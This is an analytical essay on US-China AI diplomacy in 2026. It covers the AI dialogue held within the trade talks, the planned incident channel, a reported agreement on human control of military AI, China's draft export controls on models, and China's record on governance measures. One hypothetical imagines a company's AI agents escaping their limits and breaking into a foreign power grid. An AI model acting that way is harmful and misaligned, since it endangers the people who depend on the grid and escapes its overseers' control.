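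The contacts resumed under Trump as part of the trade negotiations. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade talks in New York in September 2026. China's commerce ministry described the dialogue on 24 September in remarks carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The round also covered tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

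Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts together. They are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese text used "AI".

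Their failure to define an incident matters more than the name. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would presumably want to say quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. To do so, it would have to admit that an American model had escaped its limits, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it.

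A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts between the two countries have since recovered. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

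### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would also create a direct way to report serious incidents and would take place in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to attend an Asia-Pacific economic summit.

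Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule. Yet Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the published account, he did not make cooperation conditional on Washington withdrawing the rule.

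The next day Bessent announced a more specific result on American television. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are different rules. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first rule would appear to forbid that, and the second would probably allow it.

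The agreement does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). The same article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Bessent's account of the conversation may well be correct, but until Beijing confirms it, it is evidence only of what Washington understood.

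The second round of the AI dialogue was separate from the meeting between the presidents. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, a caption to an essay by the law professor Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the next round as set for November. Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and said that officials were preparing the agenda within the trade talks. No published report appears to confirm that He and Bessent held the round that day or to describe any results. In early December there was still no public sign that the two governments had exchanged testing methods or agreed on what counts as an incident.

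China would not necessarily be to blame for a delay. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese militaries were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, and attributes the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration. Trump and Xi had another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

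### China as a supplier that says no

In July 2026, the same month that Xi urged other governments to seize the opportunities of open-source AI, regulators were considering export controls on China's most advanced models. The commerce ministry published draft controls that October. These controls had precedents. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports. In January 2026, the ministry began to examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with Chinese export law.

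The draft does not make China's complaint about American controls simply hypocritical. Beijing has had an export control law since 2020 and has never claimed that all such controls are illegitimate. It objects that Washington defines security too broadly and applies it to chosen rivals. China could consistently make that objection if it controlled only the few models that pose serious dangers and treated foreign buyers alike. The ministry's licensing decisions will be better evidence of whether it does so than the wording of the draft.

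But the draft does undermine Chinese diplomats' broader argument that all countries have a right to access technology. Under a licensing system, an official can grant or refuse access without having to show a foreign buyer the evidence behind the decision. In 2026, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran. If a Brazilian university relied on that offer, China could still withhold the next model on security grounds, as Guo Jiakun has accused Washington of doing to others.

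Safety is a valid reason for the Chinese draft, because a government can't stop a dangerous open-weight model from spreading once it is published. But like Washington's order against foreign use of Anthropic's models, the draft does nothing about criminals at home. Controls would also keep Chinese methods from American competitors and give Beijing something to trade, as its controls on rare earths did.

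### Where acceptance stops

| Measure | China's response | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Accepted | Words |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Declined | Self-imposed limits |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Proposed | Words |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Accepted | Words |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Declined | Words, with work towards thresholds |
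| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Declined | Self-imposed limits |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Accepted | A self-imposed limit |
| AI safety association, 2025 | Created | Exchange of information |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Proposed | Words, with some exchange of information |
| A Coruña document on military AI, February 2026 | Declined, as did the United States | Self-imposed limits |
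| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued at home | Voluntary self-imposed limits |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed and hosted | Exchange of information |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Accepted | Exchange of information |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Proposed | Limits on foreigners' access |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | Accepted, according to Bessent | A self-imposed limit |

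China readily endorses statements of principle and has agreed to exchange information. It has accepted limits on itself mainly when they required it to give up little, and more readily in a short understanding between two presidents than in a longer document that others drafted. None of these measures lets outsiders check what a Chinese laboratory or military unit is doing.

No government appears to have offered China a limit on frontier AI that inspectors would verify in both countries, so the lack of inspections in the documents China accepted does not prove that it would refuse them. The documents it declined did not include inspections either, so it must have objected to their content, their authorship or the other signatories.

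### Other reasons to refuse

China's cooperation on AI has not fallen after each new American restriction, as would be expected if suspicion alone governed Beijing's conduct. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls, and Xi asked for coordination on AI risks three days after another tightening. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI dialogue with He Lifeng, had helped to write the second rule. That gave Beijing a strong reason to cancel the dialogue, had it wanted one.

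This evidence is limited because making statements and joining talks require little of China. It could attend a summit despite its suspicion and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres because of it. Suspicion does appear to affect the terms China prefers. Beijing adds complaints about monopoly to the texts it drafts, favours the United Nations, and did not sign an American declaration on military AI after signing a vaguer one at a Dutch-hosted summit.

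Military interest explains China's votes on autonomous weapons better than distrust of Washington does. The United States supported the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and opposed the one in 2025, while China abstained each time. If China had voted mainly out of distrust, it would have had some reason to change its vote when the United States changed sides. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that Chinese commanders want AI to help them act faster than an opponent. A narrow definition of forbidden weapons leaves them free to pursue that.

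China's growth policy explains why it has not capped AI training at home. In August 2025 its cabinet set a target for AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A cap on computing power would make those targets harder to reach, whether or not the United States had asked for one. India, which has much better relations with Washington, is also reluctant to restrain AI, for similar economic reasons.

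Secrecy would also make inspections unwelcome. An inspector who counted the processors in a Chinese data centre would learn how much computing power the company had and perhaps whether some of the processors were smuggled. Any government would hesitate to reveal this, especially if it distrusted a rival that might use the information. China's secrecy is not absolute, however, since it accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has procedures to protect confidential information.

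China is also cautious because it is behind the United States. It has long declined to negotiate nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. An equal limit on the size of AI models could likewise leave American companies with more experience, more chips and a permanent lead. Chinese officials could therefore refuse such a limit even if they believed the safety warnings. According to The Korea Times, the joint statement that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen covered nuclear risk reduction, which suggests that China might accept measures to reduce AI risks before it accepts limits on AI models.

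America's position makes this harder to test. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to Mint, Fox News reported the same day that he had said both he and Xi wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules. Either way, Beijing can call for global rules knowing that Washington will probably block them, and it gets credit abroad for an offer it may never have to honour.

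American officials also give China mixed signals about containment. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China", and that he thought the Chinese understood this. He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could believe Colby and still conclude that the United States intends to stay ahead.

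### Hope and doubt

A July 2026 memo by MIRI, the campaign group, collects twelve items to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. Besides Xi's speech, they include a 2023 statement by Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

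These remarks come from different offices over several years, and senior leaders made some of the strongest. That consistency is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing regards frontier risk as an American invention. But MIRI's memo lists only encouraging signs. It quotes the 2023 initiative without the clauses against monopoly and mentions none of the documents that China declined. Because every item is a statement, a signature or the founding of an organisation, the memo is good evidence that China will talk but offers little evidence of what it would give up.

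Sceptics can point out that China has warned of loss of control for years without stopping any laboratory from building a more capable model. On this reading, Beijing talks about safety to win influence at the United Nations while its companies catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who is not hostile to the talks, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

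The sceptical reading fits the commitments so far slightly better, but it assumes a refusal from a government that has not been tested. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to inspect each other's missile bases until 1987. By that standard, three years without inspections of AI laboratories is not surprising. But AI is changing much faster than missiles did, so a similar delay would leave several generations of models unchecked.

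Abiri's essay in Caixin suggests a more demanding subject for the dialogue: what developers must do before they release a system. Each government would have to state which tests it requires of its own companies, but could do so without letting in inspectors or discussing chips. China already makes companies submit public chatbots for assessment, and could add tests of whether the chatbots help users with weapons or cyberattacks. Stating its requirements would be awkward for Washington too, because Trump has revoked the American reporting rules.
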